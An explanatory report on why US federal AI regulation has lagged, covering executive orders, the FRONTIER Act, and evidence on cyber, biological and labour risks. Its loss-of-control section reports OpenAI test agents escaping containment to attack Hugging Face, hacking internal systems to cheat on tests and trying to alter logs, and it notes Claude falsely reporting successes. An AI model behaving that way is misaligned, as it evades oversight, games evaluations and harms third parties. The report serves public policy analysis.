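# Why US federal regulation of advanced AI has lagged behind development, and what guardrails have been proposed

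## Advanced AI and the federal rules that apply to it

The United States governs artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them, disclose their risks or obtain approval before releasing them. Presidents have partly filled this gap with executive orders and voluntary agreements. Several states have passed laws, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would create a federal regulator. Supporters of such a regulator argue that oversight has fallen behind a technology that could help attackers break into computer networks, help amateurs build biological weapons, and put many people out of work. Opponents answer that existing law already covers most of the harms, and that early rules would slow American companies for little gain in safety.

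### Frontier models and AGI

The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer without separate training for each task. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and the best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

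There is no agreed measure of how capable a model is, so lawmakers usually decide which models a rule covers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Several bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a top AI chip managed in 2023, would take more than 3,000 years to do that many. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would take a little under four months.

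Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. No federal statute uses the term to set rules, but forecasts of AGI account for much of the urgency in Washington. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His demanding test for AGI would be to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

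Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, an account of an interview, Legg describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he gave it even odds by 2028. Full AGI would also cover exceptional feats, such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. The two founders' forecasts are further apart than their dates suggest, because Hassabis's Einstein test belongs with Legg's full AGI. Hassabis expects that level of AI around 2028 or 2029, while Legg's timetable puts it in the 2030s.

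Both men help run a company that sells AI, which is a reason to trust what they say less, though the adjustment may be smaller than one would think. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated the pace, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's window by the same factor would put AGI between 2028 and 2035. This estimate is crude because Todd's rule of thumb comes from much shorter forecasts, but it gives some idea of the range that legislators have to plan for.

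### The forms that federal control can take

A statute is the strongest instrument. Congress passes it, the president normally signs it, and it can place new duties on private companies and penalize those that don't comply. Congress usually leaves the detail to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier models from July 2026, follows this pattern. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks (their written policies for assessing and limiting severe risks) and on the licensing of outside auditors. Without such a statute, the Commerce Department has no general authority to write these rules.

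An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies. A president can sign one quickly or revoke a predecessor's just as fast. An order can bind a company only through a power Congress has already granted. To get reports from AI developers in 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements, which need no legal authority and which companies can decline. CAISI itself exists by administrative decision. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a draft bill from June 2026 would establish it in statute.

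### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes it as imposing testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the order gave tasks to agencies, while a short part required companies training models above 10^26 operations to send the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests.

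President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, so its requirement to report test results lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Trump signed an order that promoted American leadership in AI and commissioned an action plan. The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its recommendations to federal agencies included faster construction of data centers, fewer regulations and government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, but it placed no binding requirements on developers.

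On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law that state laws could conflict with.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for government review of advanced models before release. In late September, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The SI Force has since agreed on dates with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and that the pledges remain voluntary.

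Congress has added no frontier AI statute to this list. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Whether the United States "lacks meaningful oversight"

A good deal of older US law applies to AI companies as it does to everyone else. Critics often say that the country lacks meaningful oversight of advanced AI, which is too strong if taken literally.

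The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer. The FTC could also use this power if a company publicly promises an audit under the safety accord and never commissions one, since the company may have deceived its customers. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

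The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also applies to AI, because it makes breaking into a computer a federal offense whatever tools the intruder uses. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases that involve AI. Private plaintiffs have turned to similar state law. Duball describes a class action in California that blames OpenAI for a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by claiming that its system acted autonomously.

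Product liability, which is mostly state law, lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product, but nobody yet knows how well it fits a chatbot or an autonomous agent. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harms from chatbots. The company had to disclose this because federal securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the material risks of their business. Securities law is meant to protect investors, however, so a prospectus has to mention a danger to the public only to the extent that it threatens the company's value.

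Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict which foreign buyers can get the most advanced AI chips. They have little effect on how American developers use chips in the United States.

Sector regulators come closest to what the critics want, because they already require some makers of AI products to provide evidence before release and others to report incidents. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices that contain AI before they go on sale, and in 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. But these requirements apply to particular uses of AI, and a frontier model has no particular use when its developer releases it.

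No federal law requires a frontier developer to test a general-purpose model before release, to publish what it knows about severe risks, or to report an incident such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. A company whose own tests showed that its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen would have no general federal duty to tell a safety regulator or the public before selling the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-safety statutes that address some of these issues, which is one reason the fight over state law has been so fierce.

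The Trump administration does not regard the gap as a defect. According to Lathrop GPM, the December 2025 order rests on the premise that existing federal laws suffice for AI-related concerns. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation." A serious argument for relying on existing laws is that those against fraud, intrusion and injury apply to any technology and penalize harm without requiring officials to predict which models will cause it. A testing rule written in 2023 would have locked in that year's methods. Hassabis told an interviewer that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." Kanchwala notes a tension between this remark and another report from the same month, in which Hassabis warned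 of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raise their safety standards.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes the opposite view. In remarks quoted by Duball, he says that reducing the harms of AI will take robust legal liability, regulation, and a change in the race between developers, whose unsafe decisions harm the public. The limits of the older laws support his position. Most apply only after someone has been hurt, which is tolerable for a misleading advertisement but much less so for an engineered disease. They also depend on outsiders finding out what happened. Duball cites a report by the New York Times, which had seen internal emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face breach and that the company ignored them. No federal rule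 would have alerted officials to those concerns.

The critics have the stronger argument here. Existing law works reasonably well when there is a culprit and a victim, but it works badly when only the developer knows of a severe risk.

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and the National Security Agency runs classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and says that a Senate bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If this is right, the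 United States has a fair amount of oversight in practice, but very little of it is legally binding on companies, courts or later presidents.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Any law that closes the gap must define which companies it covers, and the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed bipartisan definitions so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and its requirements increase with the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support, but the definitions below come from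 the July text.

Whether the rules apply depends on the computing power used in training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer.

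Frontier developers then fall into tiers based on their revenue and AI spending. On the first day of every month, a company adds up its gross revenue and its AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates' figures. It must meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the duties, which accumulate from one tier to the next.

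| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
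| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a government-licensed auditor for continuing assessment |

An imaginary company, Larkspur AI, has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has earned $900 million from subscriptions and spent $4 billion on training, research staff, security and testing. Larkspur would count as a large frontier developer, so it would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, but it would not need the licensed auditor. If it tripled its spending to $12 billion, its obligations would stay the same until its revenue also passed $5 billion.

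Under the double test, if Larkspur had raised the same $4 billion from investors and sold nothing, it would be in the lowest tier and have no duty to write a safety framework, even though its model would be just as dangerous. A research laboratory could plausibly be in this position if it kept its best system in-house for years.

Most of these duties refer to the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following: given help that is not publicly available toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion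 or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Obernolte and Trahan aimed this definition at sudden disasters. It does not cover job losses, however large, and nothing else in the bill addresses unemployment. It also does not cover a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A crash in share prices does not count either, because the drafters excluded lost equity value from property damage.

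Under the bill, the licensed auditors would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Developers would not have to remove that risk entirely, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful model to fail.

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by rule but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models grow past 10^26 operations and prove harmless. But better training methods let developers get the same capability from less computing, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might one day do what worries people about the largest models now. Its developer would have no obligations under the bill until Congress amended it.

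## Evidence on cyberattacks, loss of control and biological weapons

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks, models that evade control, and help with biological and other weapons. AI systems have already broken into real organizations' computers, sometimes without anyone asking them to. The evidence for biological danger, however, comes almost entirely from experiments, and the most realistic of them found little effect.

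### Claude Mythos and the search for software flaws

Breaking into a computer requires a vulnerability, which is a mistake in its software, and an exploit, which is a way to use that mistake. Both used to take scarce expertise. The worry is that AI models will supply them cheaply, letting criminals attack many more targets before the owners install a fix. Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities first, but a hospital or a water utility may take months to update its equipment.

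Attackers already use AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, but it also falsely reported some successes, so the attackers had to check its results.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic stood to gain from the announcement, because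 calling a model too dangerous to sell also promotes the company's next one, so outside tests count for more than its own.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran some of these tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn points out that the institute could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

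In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provided a fuller review, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some commentators had thought just as good, was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos, and others tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

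The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because Epoch AI had no good benchmark for it. The group instead looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organizations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect more searching rather than better models, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models.

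The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which still saves defenders a lot of time.

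If the trend held, a typical frontier model would match Mythos Preview's April performance by about November. That seven-month lead is long for the AI industry but leaves Congress little time to legislate. On September 1, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest of these capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies restricted their models voluntarily, although in June the administration used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two later Anthropic models. A less cautious competitor that reaches the same level could choose not to restrict its model.

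### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most quoted claim about Mythos. He said at a June 11 hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and U.S. Cyber Command.

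The hearing does little to support the claim. The Senate Banking Committee's notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute. Neither Rudd nor anyone else from the NSA testified, so the record contains only a senator's account of what Rudd had told him.

An official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press confirmed a weaker version of the claim, saying that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly secure government systems together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

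*The Economist* quoted Warner, and social media users exaggerated the quotation into news that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned against reading Warner literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions," and regretted leaving out the caveats.

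Mythos therefore probably found flaws in classified systems quickly, in an exercise the government had agreed to. Nobody has said publicly whether it got into those systems, or how much people helped it. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, but his example only partly supports this. The government ran this test without a mandate, because Anthropic was willing to cooperate.

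### The PHP flaws

On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had discovered the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would work out how to use them faster than website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

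By October 26, no one had reported large-scale exploitation, although attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but five days is a short time, and a careful intruder might stay hidden for months. It also matters that defenders found the flaws first, because a criminal group running the same audit would have given no warning.

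A law on frontier models would have done little here, since the researchers were using AI for the purpose its developers recommend. The federal weakness in a case like this is staffing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the model-testing center CAISI, helps companies and local governments respond to such flaws. It had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Later in June the administration pledged to rehire 600 people, which Warner welcomed in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026).

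### Weaknesses in cryptography

When someone finds a mistake in a program, its makers can send out a fix. But encryption can fail because the mathematical problem it relies on turns out to be easier to solve than people thought. Everyone who uses that method then has to switch to another, which can take years.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses of this deeper kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the government. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government adopted to protect against future quantum computers.

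Outsiders have little information for judging how serious this is. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other federal agencies had said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance did not say anyone had broken the older algorithms. Experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke two days before the companies confirmed their findings.

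Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and was much less calm. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families that secure most web traffic. He may have been advising caution rather than describing the findings.

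In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in operation. The December findings, a few months later, concern cryptography that people use now, and they led the NSA to issue a warning.

A threat that is years away can matter today because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A secret that has to last ten years may be exposed before then. An executive order from June gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that know most about the weaknesses, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, about eight years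 before the government's final deadline. The administration says it has sped up its effort since June.

Disclosure also depended on the companies' goodwill. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but no federal AI statute required them to. The incident-reporting duties in pending bills might not have covered a mathematical discovery, since they mostly concern events such as theft or loss of control.

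The companies defend this kind of research by pointing out, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser does, that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for testing existing models. Whether it also supports building stronger ones depends on how far behind the adversaries are, and the companies gave no estimate.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

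In these cases, people decided what the models should look for. Loss of control instead means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. In the usual account, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and if breaking a rule is the quickest way to complete one, training can teach the model to break rules. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a more capable one might get out of its test environment, hide what it had done and keep going.

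In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and in June an alert failed to stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 11, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. There were roughly 700 of them, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production systems.

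Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it publicly without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack until about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware.

Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets; the agents were not looking for anything they could sell. Before the attack, agents had also hacked OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on cybersecurity tests or get wider internet access, and some had tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI described actions that "no human directed," and found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

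All this can be read as an engineering failure. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, had sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior, and kept the models in a container that was not secure. The remedy would then be better containment, and the company has promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. There are good reasons for this reading. The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the tests, and people stopped them within days, so the incident is weak evidence for scenarios in which humans permanently lose control.

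But it should not be too comforting. OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing. Carelessness at one company does little to explain why three of the best-funded developers had the same kind of accident in the same period.

Congress reacted quickly but so far has not passed a law. By July 23 House members had unveiled a bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the attack. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language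 to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Five Democratic senators complained in a letter to the administration that its oversight of frontier models was unpredictable (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

The incident exposes a regulatory gap earlier in a model's life than much of the public debate assumes. OpenAI had not released these models, so a rule that took effect only at release would have come too late. So would the voluntary government review under the June order, which is timed to a planned release. The dangerous activity was testing, which many reformers want more of. No federal AI rule required OpenAI to contain its models securely, halt the evaluation after the alert in June, or tell the victim in July.

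OpenAI eventually published a detailed technical report, alongside reports by two independent research firms. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report critical safety incidents would probably cover a case like this, because it applies once training has begun.

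### Biological weapons

The fear about biological weapons is that AI could supply expertise that few people have. Much information about dangerous pathogens is already public, but using it takes training and practical skill. If a model can answer questions and correct mistakes as a patient expert would, it might enable a novice to attempt what now takes a specialist, or a specialist to attempt something worse. No biological attack is publicly known to have depended on AI.

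Developers have taken the possibility seriously in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company had asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

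OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. It treated the model as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, kept these precautions. The cards are therefore evidence that the companies could not show their models to be safe, but they do not establish that the models are dangerous.

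AI models appear highly capable on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) consists of questions about practical problems in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of them correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

Novices can also draw on this knowledge, at least for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices could have used them more effectively.

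*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group used AI models and the internet, while the other used the internet alone. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

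AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance with AI) to 2.62.

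This trial is the best evidence available on novices, and it should lower estimates of how much mid-2025 models could help an amateur. It is not conclusive, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models are also well over a year old, which is a long time in AI. The participants were ordinary volunteers, whereas a group planning an attack might have more money, more time and some relevant training.

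There is less evidence on experts, who may be the greater worry because they already have the practical skill the novices lacked. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now so outdated that the study is mainly useful as a template for a new one.

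### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders would be worthwhile whether or not AI gives much help to people trying to make biological weapons. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check whether an order resembles part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Someone with excellent guidance from an AI would still have to obtain the material, so screening can stop an attack without anyone having to predict what a model can do.

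The federal government has tried to encourage screening by attaching conditions to research funding. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led the White House science office to publish a framework in 2024 under which federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screen orders. It was due to take effect in April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for screening as a condition of federal funding and proposed that sellers share information about suspicious customers.

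A condition on research grants does not cover buyers without grants, who would probably include any terrorist. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Screening software also needs updating. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that screening programs missed, and they worked with the programs' makers to fix most of the weakness. Of the federal gaps in this area, the lack of a screening mandate looks the easiest to fix, because a mandate would place no limits on AI developers and has supporters in both parties.

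### Harm, capability and forecast

Arguments about AI risk often move from actual events to model behavior in tests and then to predictions, although the three deserve different weight.

| Risk | Demonstrated harm | Demonstrated capability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Spies using Claude got into a few organizations in 2025 | Mythos builds exploits well ahead of the earlier trend; models have helped find weaknesses in cryptography now in use | A wave of attacks on hospitals, utilities and other critical services |
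| Loss of control | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Models from several developers have hacked real systems during testing | A model that people cannot stop |
| Biological weapons | None publicly known | Models outscore virologists on written problems; mid-2025 models gave novices little or no help in the laboratory | An amateur or a small group causes an epidemic |

The forecasts about cyberattacks are the most specific. In June a group of allied intelligence agencies warned of attacks using frontier AI and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat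 warning* (2026). Several of the signers sell security products, and "months" is too vague to be easily proven wrong. The intelligence agencies have less to sell, so their warning deserves more weight. The PHP flaws were the closest thing to a test of these predictions, and the first days went better than many people had feared.

The case for federal rules is therefore strongest for how developers contain their models during testing and whom they tell when containment fails, because harm has already happened there. The case for rules about who may release a model, and when, depends more on capability tests and forecasts.

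## Evidence on job losses and the proposed responses

Job losses fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Congress has dealt with them in separate bills, most of which would collect information without restricting what employers do. AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The best evidence of harm is that young people are finding it harder to get hired in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

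### How AI could displace workers

The most direct way for AI to cause job losses is for an employer to buy software that does a worker's tasks and then dismiss the worker. If many employers did this, layoffs and claims for unemployment benefits would rise within months.

An employer can also keep its staff but hire fewer new people, which leaves layoff statistics flat. The effect appears in hiring rates and then in the number of young people with jobs, because young people depend on getting a first job.

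AI can also shift demand between firms. A firm that uses AI to cut its prices may sell more and need more staff, while a competitor loses customers and cuts jobs for what looks like an ordinary business reason. Total employment may barely change even if many people have to switch occupations. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates AI's effect on a firm's overall productivity from its effect on the tasks left for each type of worker. A firm can therefore grow because of AI and still hire fewer junior workers.

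### The national figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, combines a household survey of who is working or looking for work with an employer survey of how many people are on payrolls. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, effectively no change, after rising by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

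Unemployment fell because the labor force had shrunk by about a million, even though slightly fewer people had jobs than a year before. Retirement, lower immigration and revised population estimates can all shrink the labor force, so the drop in unemployment is weak evidence of how AI affects jobs. Economists found the jobs report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

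Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a wave of layoffs. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year. Among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, whose work AI can often do, the unemployment rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. But that age limit excludes most new graduates, and neither survey collects employers' reasons for cutting jobs.

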